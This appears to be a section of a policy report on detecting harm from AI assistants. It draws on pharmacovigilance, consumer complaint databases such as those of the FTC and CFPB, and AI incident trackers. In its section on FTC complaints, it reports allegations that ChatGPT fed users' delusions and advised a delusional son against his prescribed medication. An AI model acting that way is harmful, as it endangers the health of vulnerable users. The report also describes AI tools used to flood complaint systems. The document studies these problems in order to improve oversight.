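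Dubrall and colleagues warn that most older studies of underreporting are probably out of date, because reporting duties have changed and the number of reports has grown. The Swiss study by Weber and colleagues, published in May 2026, is a useful check. Swiss law requires health professionals to report any reaction serious enough to put a patient in hospital. The researchers searched about 23,500 admissions to four hospitals, mostly from the second half of 2023, for a diagnosis code for a drug-induced illness or a supplementary code naming a drug as the cause. They read 814 of the flagged files, stopping once they had confirmed 200 drug-related admissions. About 25% of the flagged cases they read were therefore real (the codes' positive predictive value).

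They estimated from these results that the four hospitals have roughly 500 drug-related admissions a year. Between 2018 and 2022, the same hospitals sent Swissmedic an average of 18 reports a year, equal to 3.6% of that estimate. The share of admissions reported was probably lower, because the 18 included reactions that had not caused an admission. However, 56 of the 200 confirmed cases were acute poisonings, including by sedatives and painkillers, and some doctors may not think of an overdose as something to report.

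Lack of time can't fully explain the gap. The researchers needed a median of one minute to screen a file and eight minutes to compile and send a report. At that pace, screening all 814 files and sending the 200 reports would take about 40 hours.

Mild reactions go almost entirely unreported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, studied two kinds of eye drops made by their employer, Laboratorios Sophia. Over five and a half years, the company sold about 195 million daily doses of its glaucoma drops and received 75 reports of reactions to them. When staff telephoned 246 Peruvian patients who were using the drops, they recorded 94 reactions within 60 days, all of them mild. At that rate per dose, the company had received about one report for every 16,600 reactions. The comparison is rough,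 because the sales covered many countries, some of the doses may never have been used, and patients who expect a call may mention trivial symptoms. Even if it is wrong by a factor of 100, more than 99% of these reactions went unreported.

### Why doctors and patients stay silent

Aung and colleagues summarise a review of 50 studies on why health professionals do not report suspected drug harms. The most common reason was ignorance of what to report, which appeared in 95% of the studies, followed by lethargy (77%), reluctance to report a mere suspicion (72%) and fear of litigation or investigation (24%). *An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 surveys, most of them from Asia and Africa. Depending on the survey, between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of professionals did not know that their country had a national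 centre for drug safety.

Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) covers 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not recognise the reaction or did not know they could report it. Some believed that only safe drugs reach the market, and others found the form too much work or had already recovered. Education influenced reporting in three studies, and in all three the better educated were more likely to report. An authority that relies on reports will therefore hear less about harm to people with little schooling.

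Aung and colleagues describe a Portuguese trial in which training visits to health professionals raised reporting about tenfold, but the effect was greatest in the first four months and then faded.

Some underreporting is deliberate, and not all of it is harmful. In a survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 75.6% of physicians said a reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known, and 71.1% said a reason was that it was too trivial. They were most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. The eye-drop data show the same pattern. Reactions missing from the product information made up 25% of the spontaneous reports on the glaucoma drops but only 3% of the reactions found by telephone. If doctors mostly leave out what the regulator already knows, an underreporting rate of 94% means less lost information than it seems to.

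This filter screens out diffuse harm. When an employee loses two weeks' pay because of an AI assistant's wrong answer, the harm looks minor and its cause is uncertain. These are two of the main reasons doctors give for not reporting drug reactions, even though they have a professional duty to report and are trained to recognise reactions.

### Finding a signal in the proportions

A regulator that receives reports of 4% of cases can still notice that one drug's reports look different from those for other drugs. Disproportionality analysis does this by comparing proportions within the database, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many people took each drug. The simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 21,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern drug A, and the regulator wants to know whether drug A causes liver failure.

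| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Liver failure makes up 30 of 1,000 reports for drug A, or 3%, and 100 of 20,000 for all other drugs, or 0.5%. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

(30 / 1,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

If drug A's reports had the same mix as other drugs' reports, five of them would concern liver failure. Under a common rule of thumb, a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 97, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 4.0 to 9.0.

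As in the comparison of groups within one set of reports, general underreporting cancels out, because the 30 and the 1,000 shrink together.

But a ratio of 6 does not mean that drug A multiplies the risk of liver failure by six. If the drug caused fewer other reactions, and reports of them fell from 970 to 470, the ratio would rise to 12 even though no more patients had suffered liver failure. A drug that doubled every kind of reaction would still have a ratio of 1. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. *Safety profile of herpes zoster vaccines in the United States*, which applies disproportionality analysis to shingles vaccines, states that active surveillance must confirm any signal.

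### Distortion by publicity and novelty

The cancelling fails when people become more likely to report one reaction to one drug. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 reports about drug A are of liver failure, which gives a ratio of 2. A television programme then triples the chance that a doctor reports liver failure after drug A and changes nothing else. Liver failure then accounts for 30 of 1,020 reports, and the ratio rises to 5.9. Researchers call this the notoriety effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* also describes a spillover effect, in which attention to one drug increases reports about similar ones.

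*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) cites research on hormonal contraceptives, whose possible psychiatric effects had attracted media coverage. Patients sent 23.5% of the reports before the coverage and 98.6% afterwards. The share of reports relating mainly to anxiety and depression rose from 10.6% to 38.8%. The ratio would rise whether women had recognised a genuine side effect after reading about it or had blamed the contraceptive for an illness with another cause.

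Heavy reporting of one drug can also hide a problem with another, which is called the masking effect. Suppose a scandal over drug B adds 1,000 reports of liver failure to the database in the table. Liver failure now accounts for 1,100 of the 21,000 reports about drugs other than A, or 5.2%. Drug A's ratio drops from 6 to about 0.6, and the signal disappears, although nothing about drug A has changed.

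New drugs draw more reports than old ones. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how reports about a drug peak around two years after its authorisation, a pattern now called the Weber effect. Graeff and colleagues looked for such biases by comparing 2,022 spontaneous reports from German doctors with 2,215 reactions that trained staff had recorded in four emergency departments. Cholesterol-lowering and other lipid-modifying drugs, a group that included recently approved products, were suspected most often in the doctors' reports, at 21.2%. They were not among the top five in the emergency departments, where drugs against blood clots were suspected most often.

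The patients in the reports were also younger. Their median age was 61, compared with 73 in the emergency departments, and 10.8% were aged 80 or over, compared with 27.3%. Some of this difference reflects who goes to an emergency department. But doctors also find it hardest to identify a drug as the cause in old people who take many medicines.

### Myocarditis and rofecoxib

Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination suited spontaneous reporting. Myocarditis is rare in healthy teenagers, and after an mRNA vaccine it usually began within days of the second dose, so a doctor who saw a 16-year-old boy with chest pain had good reason to ask about the injection. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that people are more likely to report serious events like this to VAERS than minor ones. *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations*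 found an excess in the reports after second doses among adolescents and younger males, the same groups the subgroup test described earlier picks out.

US authorities also knew how many doses people of each age and sex had received, so they could compare the reports with the number of cases expected without vaccination. By 11 June 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 128 preliminary reports of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) in boys aged 12 to 17 within a week of a second dose. It had expected four at most. News coverage that led doctors to report more of their cases could not easily explain the difference, because the expected figure already included every case, reported or not. Only a large number of wrong diagnoses could have produced such an excess without a real effect.

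A low count is much less informative. *Safety Monitoring of JYNNEOS Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak* gives a VAERS reporting rate for myocarditis of 1.53 per million first doses and 2.99 per million second doses. The estimated background rate was 21.6 cases per million people per 30 days. So even if the vaccine caused no myocarditis, more cases should have occurred by coincidence in the month after vaccination than were reported to VAERS. Most of those cases evidently went unreported, so VAERS could also have missed a modest real risk from the vaccine.

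Rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, raised the risk of heart attack. Many of its users had arthritis and were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway. They took the tablets daily, often for months, so the timing of a heart attack did not point to the drug. A doctor treating a 68-year-old smoker could attribute a heart attack to age and smoking. The signal that Patadia and colleagues found in the reports appeared only after the drug had been withdrawn.

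Clinical trials revealed the danger of the painkiller rofecoxib. In the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks were several times as common in the rofecoxib group. The investigators knew how many people had taken each drug and followed all of them, so they could detect the difference without a doctor first suspecting a connection.

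Even then the response was slow. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to add a warning about heart risks to the label, but industry objected and the negotiations took more than a year. The text appeared in the less prominent "precautions" section, which described the finding's clinical significance as unknown. Detecting the risk earlier would have achieved little if the agency had then spent the extra time negotiating the label.

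Lexchin notes that clinical trials typically enrol at most 5,000 patients and may miss any side effect that affects fewer than about one person in 1,700. At that rate, there is a 5% chance that none of 5,000 patients will have the reaction. Trials are therefore best at finding fairly common harms that appear during the trial, while spontaneous reports are best at finding rare and striking ones. Both can miss a drug's effect if it makes a common illness slightly more common over several years.

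### Searching insurance records

Rofecoxib was one reason the US Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system for active surveillance, which means systematically searching existing records for harm without waiting for reports. The FDA started a pilot called Mini-Sentinel in 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016.

Most of Sentinel's data come from health insurers and cover well over 100 million people. Insurers record which prescriptions their members collected, which diagnoses doctors and hospitals billed for, and when each person joined and left. The joining and leaving dates distinguish members who stayed healthy from those who moved to another insurer. Each insurer keeps its own records in a common format. A coordinating centre sends all the insurers the same program, and they run it and return summary results, so Sentinel doesn't need a central database of patients.

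To find out whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an old one, analysts typically compare people who have just started either drug. They match the two groups on age, illnesses and other medicines, then count hospital admissions for bleeding while people take the drug. This gives a rate of admissions with a known denominator, and it doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows the benefit. After its US approval in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for decades. Mini-Sentinel's data showed no higher rate of bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among those of warfarin. Doctors were apparently less likely to report bleeding with warfarin because they expected it. But that first analysis made little adjustment for differences between patients.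 In 2014 the FDA published a more careful study of over 134,000 Medicare patients, which found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin but more in the stomach and intestines.

Sentinel can also measure risks too small for most studies to detect. Its vaccine programme found that the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq causes about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception (a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another) per 100,000 infants who receive a first dose. The FDA added this to the product information in 2013. Researchers already had reason to suspect this risk because an earlier rotavirus vaccine had left the market in 1999 over the same problem. Sentinel's best-known results generally concern risks already suspected from reports, trials or experience with similar products. Analysts can also scan thousands of diagnoses at once for an unexpected excess, but most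 studies begin with a specific drug and harm.

The system is weakest where doctors have no code for the harm. In 2013 the FDA warned that olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, can cause a severe intestinal illness resembling coeliac disease. The agency had 23 detailed reports of serious cases, and in many of them the patient recovered after stopping the drug. The illness had no diagnosis code, so Mini-Sentinel's analysts had to search millions of insurance records for coeliac disease instead. The FDA considered the results hard to interpret, so the detailed reports were more useful in this case.

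### What an everyday assistant lacks

Both methods depend on information that medicine routinely collects. The table compares that information with what exists for a general-purpose chat assistant.

| Information | For a drug | For an everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Named product | Name and maker; for vaccines, also the lot | The name stays the same while the model behind it changes; other companies sell products built on the same model |
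| Dose | Amount and dates of treatment | No agreed unit; one wrong answer can do all the harm |
| Exposure | Prescriptions or doses, often on record outside the company | The provider can count conversations, but not the other people whom the answers affect |
| Trained reporters | Doctors, pharmacists and nurses, often with a duty to report | Nobody whose job includes asking whether AI was involved |
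| Coded outcomes | Standard codes for illnesses, and some for a drug as the cause | No shared list of harms and no code for AI as the cause |

The missing model version is one of the easier gaps to fill. A provider knows which version produced an answer, even if the user doesn't, and could attach it to any complaint sent from within the product. It could then calculate a proportional reporting ratio from its own complaints. If wrong advice on employment law made up 3% of complaints about one version and 0.5% of complaints about the others, the ratio would be 6, as in the example above, and the provider would not need to know how many people had asked about employment law.

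The ratio would not reveal a mistake that all versions made. Drug A stands out only because other drugs cause liver failure less often. Assistants from different companies may have learned the same outdated notice period from the same websites, and tools from different vendors may run on a single model. A regulator comparing complaints about these products would then see similar proportions for each.

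Novelty would distort reports about AI more than it distorts reports about drugs. Reports about a medicine peak around two years after its authorisation and then settle, but AI companies now replace their models within months. Complaints about a new version might therefore reflect curiosity and press coverage for most of the time it is in use.

The lack of people trained to report harm is harder to fix. A patient with a severe rash sees a doctor who knows that drugs cause rashes and asks what she has been taking. The dismissed employee may not consult anyone, and a union adviser or lawyer would have no more reason than a tribunal to ask about AI. Even doctors report only a small share of the reactions they see.

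Active surveillance would also need a record of the cause. Weber and colleagues could find drug-related admissions because hospital coders had already entered a code for a drug-induced illness or for a drug as the cause. Sentinel doesn't need such a code, but only because it can link each person's prescriptions to their diagnoses. An employment tribunal's files might show thousands of claims for unpaid notice, but not which employers had consulted an assistant, and nobody could link the files to the conversations.

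No one can say what share of harms from AI assistants goes unreported. Mittmann and colleagues could estimate underreporting for toxic epidermal necrolysis because almost every patient ends up in a hospital, which records the case whether or not anybody reports it. No single kind of institution records the harms from everyday AI use. Some come to a tribunal, a clinic or a bank, and many never come to any institution. The 94% underreporting figure from drug safety is therefore a poor guide to AI, and probably too low, since drug safety has professional reporters and patients who know that they took a drug.

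Exposure is easier to establish for an AI assistant than for a drug. A pharmacy's records show that a patient collected her tablets, but not whether she swallowed them. An assistant's provider may hold the exact words of the answer, along with the time and the question that led to it, and companies have begun to analyse such conversations on a large scale. But providers seldom learn the outcome, whereas drug regulators usually start from the outcome and have to establish the exposure.

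## What consumer complaint databases catch and miss

Consumer authorities rely on reports from people who lost money, whereas drug-safety reporting relies heavily on professionals who know what to look for. Consumer complaint records are therefore a better guide to what the dismissed employee might do. The best evidence on these records comes from the United States, where economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have compared complaints with surveys of fraud victims and with fraudulent companies' customer lists.

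### Who complains

Using FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, Anderson (2021) found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* that victims complained to somebody other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. This share hardly changed between surveys. Most of these complaints went to businesses, with about 30% of victims complaining to the seller or manufacturer and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies, and fewer than 1% complained to a state or federal authority.

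People complained most about losses they could see. Of the victims billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did.

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) offers the explanation that many frauds involve credence goods, products whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Someone who takes a useless herbal supplement and feels better may credit the supplement. Advice from a chat assistant is often a credence good too. An employer who asks how much notice is required and is wrongly told four weeks is unlikely to spot the error, because an employer who knew the rule would not have needed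 to ask.

In a companion study published in 2020, Raval matched complaints with customer lists from nine enforcement cases in which every purchaser counted as a victim. In some cases where victims lost $40 to $90 on average, only about one in 2,500 complained. Where losses were much larger, closer to one in ten did. These rates may overstate how often victims complain, because authorities choose cases partly on the basis of complaints and would be unlikely to pursue a fraud that nobody reported. The employee's €1,000 loss is well above the small losses in these cases, so the amount alone should not stop her from complaining if she notices it.

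Complaints can also mislead an authority about where the victims are. Raval analysed 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018 and found higher rates per head in heavily Black areas and in areas with many college graduates, and lower rates in heavily Hispanic areas. In nine enforcement cases, victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as victims in heavily White areas. After Raval corrected for differences in how likely victims were to complain, Hispanic and non-Hispanic areas had similar rates of fraud, and areas with many graduates had no more fraud than others. Heavily Black areas still had much higher rates. The correction assumes that the nine cases represent fraud in general, which is a strong assumption for so few cases.

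When Congress asked the FTC for a strategy against fraud in Black and Hispanic communities, the agency's plan included visits to areas that sent few complaints. An authority overseeing AI could likewise treat a lack of complaints from a group of heavy users as a reason to look for harm.

Better forms increase the number of completed complaints, but only to a limited extent. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) examines the FTC's redesign of its complaint website in October 2020. The agency cut the complaint process from seven steps to two, let people tell their story at the start and explained how it would use their reports. Completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors did not change, so the increase came from people who would otherwise have given up partway through.

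The new complaints were shorter and easier to read, which may mean the redesign reached less sophisticated consumers. But it did not close the gap between White and non-White victims. The largest increases were in complaints about telemarketing and impostor scams, where most people who receive a call lose nothing. In the earlier illustration, where 10,000 harms led to 12 usable reports, a 28% rise would add about three reports.

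### What happens to a complaint at the CFPB

The FTC warned on its old website that it could not resolve individual complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for financial products, instead passes each complaint to the company and expects an answer. People can complain online, by phone or by post, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026).

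According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies, nearly always within a day. A company has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It labels its response as monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as correcting a credit report) or an explanation without relief. The consumer can then comment on the response.

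The bureau publishes complaints in a database without personal details. It first confirms that the person complaining was a customer of the company and merges duplicate filings, according to Dou and Roh's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*.

In 2025 companies responded to 37% of complaints with non-monetary relief and to 53% with only an explanation. Fewer than 1% of complaints ended with money, but the share was 12% for credit cards.

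Companies also influence which complaints the public can see. If a company returns a complaint because it suspects the consumer of fraud, the bureau leaves the complaint out of the database. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one nationwide credit reporting company accounted for more than 90% of them. Either that company received an unusually large share of the fraudulent complaints or it applied the label more freely than its competitors. Researchers who use the public database would miss any genuine complaints among those returned.

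Forwarding complaints about AI to the provider would let it check what its assistant wrote. But the employee has no account with the provider, so it couldn't look her up as a bank can look up a customer who complains. She would need her former employer's help to identify the conversation.

### Whether patterns in complaints lead to action

An agency can respond to millions of complaints without noticing patterns among them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau focuses on resolving individual cases. To their knowledge, insights from its complaint database have never led to further enforcement or legislation. They contrast this with VAERS, whose staff look for vaccine reactions that appear more often than expected.

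The CFPB gives a different account in *How we keep you safe*, where it describes using the database to spot sudden increases and emerging trends. Its *The Bureau’s Enforcement Work* lists complaints, whistleblowers and referrals from other authorities among the sources that can lead to an investigation. An academic study by Littwin (2016) found that the bureau made significant use of complaints in its regulatory work, although its record in settling disputes was mixed. *What Does the CFPB Complaint Database Tell Us*, by the consultancy NERA, describes a lawsuit against a student-loan servicer in which the bureau relied on the number of complaints borrowers had filed.

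Complaints therefore play some part in enforcement. The narrower claim by Dai and colleagues is harder to refute, because the bureau's statements are general and citing complaints in a lawsuit does not show that they prompted the investigation. Ankura, another consultancy, reviewed 325 enforcement actions in *Analyzing 10 Years of CFPB Enforcement Activity* and saw a "notable disconnect" between what consumers complained about and what the bureau pursued. Some disconnect is to be expected, since a common grievance may be legal and a serious violation may draw few complaints.

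Enforcement can also prompt complaints. Complaints about bank accounts jumped in early 2025 after the bureau announced several enforcement cases. Anyone who later compared the number of complaints with the number of cases could easily have concluded that the complaints led to the cases.

The data do contain useful patterns. Dou and Roh found that after the bureau made mortgage complaints public in 2013, mortgage applications fell the following year at banks that had drawn more complaints (summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, 2020). The fall was larger where the complaints were more severe and where banks faced more competition. Borrowers evidently learned something new from the complaints, so an authority could have done so too.

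### Complaints about GM's ignition switches

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began selling cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine would stop, the steering would become heavy, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to about 2.6 million vehicles. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

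Over 11 years, drivers sent the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), more than 260 complaints about the affected models switching off while moving, or about two a month, according to a *New York Times* count. In September 2007 the head of NHTSA's defects assessment division proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in two of the models, the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. An agency panel rejected it that November because the cars did not stand out from comparable ones. Staff looked again in 2010 and still saw no trend.

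The stalling complaints and the airbag complaints described symptoms of the same defect, but nobody at NHTSA connected them. Every car model stalls sometimes, and airbags don't inflate in every crash, so neither set of complaints looked unusual on its own. A Wisconsin state trooper had made the connection in February 2007, in a report on a crash that killed two teenagers, and NHTSA had a copy. A congressional committee concluded in 2014 that the agency's staff had not properly understood how the airbags worked.

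The agency also had few people to read the complaints. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one employee did the initial screening of about 330 complaints a day and passed on roughly one in ten. More complaints might not have helped, because the agency needed somebody who knew how the switch affected the airbags. GM's engineers had known since at least 2004 that the switch could slip.

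Errors by AI assistants could be just as hard to connect. The same wrong rule about notice periods might lead one employee to file a wage claim, another to complain about a payroll program, and a third to complain to the union about a rude employer. An authority that sorted these complaints by subject would see three unrelated grievances. The assistant's provider could find the common answer in its records if somebody told it what to search for.

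### Complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT

People have used the FTC's general complaint system to report AI assistants. In October 2025, *WIRED* reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the agency had received between January 2023 and August 2025. That is six or seven complaints a month about a product that had about 700 million weekly users worldwide by the end of the period. *WIRED* had to request the records because the FTC's database, unlike the CFPB's, is open only to law enforcement.

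Most of the complaints were about ordinary problems, such as being unable to cancel a subscription or being unhappy with an essay the chatbot had written. This fits Anderson's finding that people complain most readily about an unwanted charge, which they can see on a bank statement.

At least seven complaints, all from March to August 2025, were much more serious, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions, paranoia or another mental health crisis. In one, a mother in Utah reported that the chatbot was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication.

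Seven of the 200 complaints (3.5%) mentioned delusions. If even 0.5% of complaints about other software did, the proportional reporting ratio used in drug safety would be 7, high enough to count as a signal. Press coverage in the spring of 2025 may have prompted some of these complaints, but the pattern would still justify a closer look.

Someone at the FTC would have had to think of counting complaints about delusions to find this pattern. The agency's form sorts complaints by consumer-protection issue and offers "something else" for anything that doesn't fit, so reports of a new kind of harm could easily end up in that category. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Lawsuits and news reports had already described harm to teenagers by then, so the complaints were at most one reason for the inquiry.

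### Complaints written with AI

Chat assistants also make it easier to write a complaint, and complaint systems are growing fast. The CFPB's annual reports give these totals:

| Year | Complaints received | Multiple of the 2019 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | 1 |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 18.8 |

About 88% of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reporting. The CFPB says new technologies, including language models and AI agents, enable "bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". It also blames credit-repair firms that use its complaint portal as a business tool, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain.

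The figures don't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Complaint volume nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The complaint form lets one person complain about up to four companies in a single session, so there are fewer complainants than complaints. The bureau regards credit reporting as the main source of abuse, but complaints about everything else still roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025.

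The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, attributes the increase to widespread errors in credit reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The three nationwide credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many of those complaints may have been justified, or the bureaus may have found it cheaper to delete an entry than to dispute it. The CFPB also found that the bureaus had applied the "non-monetary relief" label inconsistently.

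*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identifies 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or credible outside sources attributed to AI, across 11 jurisdictions. Ten of the surges were in regulatory complaints. In nearly all cases, AI appeared to supply the text while people handled the rest of the process themselves. The method cannot show that AI caused the surges, and only some of those with yearly figures began around ChatGPT's release.

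British public bodies say they are receiving more and longer complaints, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* (November 2026). For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained data showing a recent upsurge at the country's main complaints services, but noted that direct evidence of AI's role is limited.

This growth makes it harder for an authority looking for new harms to detect a small rise. In 2019 the CFPB received about 155,000 credit-reporting complaints. If complaints arrive independently, the square-root rule used earlier puts the chance variation at about 390, so a rise of 800 would be more than twice the chance variation. With 5.8 million complaints, a rise would have to exceed about 4,800 to pass the same test. If the complaints came in batches of ten near-copies, the threshold would be about 15,000, because each batch moves the count by ten at once. These thresholds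 also assume that people's readiness to complain stays constant, which is plainly untrue when the total doubles every year.

Duplicates are also becoming harder to remove. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that credit bureaus have used software that rejects batches of complaints sharing the same phrases, and that the CFPB noted as early as January 2023 that consumers were using ChatGPT to draft complaints in this situation. A language model can word the same complaint differently each time, so an authority may mistake one person's campaign for many independent reports. Hundreds of real victims who ask the same assistant for help may also send letters so alike that a filter discards them.

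An authority can use language models to read and sort the complaints, so staff numbers matter less than they did at NHTSA. But the models can't verify a fluent account from its text alone. In June 2026 the CFPB said that, without reforms, it could not rely on its complaint data to reflect consumers' actual experiences.

The CFPB now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number. It also tells people to dispute credit-report errors with the credit bureaus first and wait 45 days before complaining to it, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* reports that everyone sees the notices, including people complaining about a mortgage. Completed complaints rose 28% when the FTC's redesign removed steps, so the CFPB's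 added steps will probably drive away some people with real grievances as well as some abusers.

Schmitz and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other public services, where fees and similar barriers reduce demand fastest but often make access less equal. They recommend building digital identity checks into the most exposed services before demand surges. Such checks would help an authority recognise when one person has sent many complaints, but would not show whether the complaints were true.

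AI could also help people discover harm. The dismissed employee might paste her letter into her own AI assistant and ask whether four weeks' notice is correct. If the assistant answered correctly, she would learn that she is owed two more weeks' pay. It could then draft her claim within minutes, though the claim would still name only her employer.

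## What AI incident trackers record

Consumer agencies designed their complaint forms for billing disputes and scams, so a harm from an AI assistant tends to end up under "something else". Public incident trackers exist to record such harms. The two largest general ones are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news reports, so they usually record a harm only after a journalist has covered it.

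### How the two trackers work

Volunteers use a web form to send the AI Incident Database links to articles about AI systems that caused harm. An editor checks each article and either opens a new numbered incident or adds the article to an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so a self-driving car that runs a red light counts even if it hits no one.

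By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search foreign-language news with translation software. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent only one report and a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people read.

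The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. On 16 November, the newest entry on its front page was number 1828. Entry numbers run slightly ahead of the true count, so the total was probably near 1,800.

The OECD's monitor automatically finds and classifies news about AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The model then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles. For example, an incident with three articles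 becomes a hazard if the model classifies two of them as describing hazards.

Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title and summary and to label the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. To avoid duplicates, the system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and has a model check whether any describes the same event. The system collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A death, a lawsuit months later and a settlement a year after that could produce three entries.

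In spring 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 3 December, it listed about 19,565 entries of both kinds. Of the nine entries shown for the previous day, six were hazards, including a warning by Elon Musk that AI could destroy humanity and a talk to students by the Greek prime minister about deepfakes. The total is therefore higher than the number of harms the monitor has found.

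The AI Incident Database has a different problem with labels. Its volunteers and partner researchers used to apply them by hand, and by 2024 the two main classification schemes each covered fewer than 220 of more than 750 incidents. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes using a language model to label the whole collection, and to relabel it when somebody proposes a better scheme. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the researchers had not fully validated a tool of this kind when they released it in January 2026.

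An entry in either tracker can cover one victim or thousands. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a man in Somerset who lost £140,000 to a deepfake advertisement and one for a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. If a newspaper discovered that 5,000 dismissed employees had lost pay because an AI assistant gave them the same wrong answer, the trackers would probably record that as a single incident too.

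### Which harms reach the news

The definitions would cover the dismissed employee's case. The OECD counts any event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of laws that protect labour rights, and it sets no minimum loss. But no newspaper would report two weeks' missing pay. A journalist would need many such cases, and somebody would first have to discover that the employees had all used the same AI assistant.

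Mengesha and colleagues describe the filters a harm must pass through to reach an incident database. These resemble the steps between a harm and a complaint, but a record of the harm must also survive and the database must pick up the report. They judge that the harms most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and have an English-speaking victim who can attract attention. Their example is an American chatbot that produces something shocking. The exchange goes viral and the company issues a public statement. At the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern.

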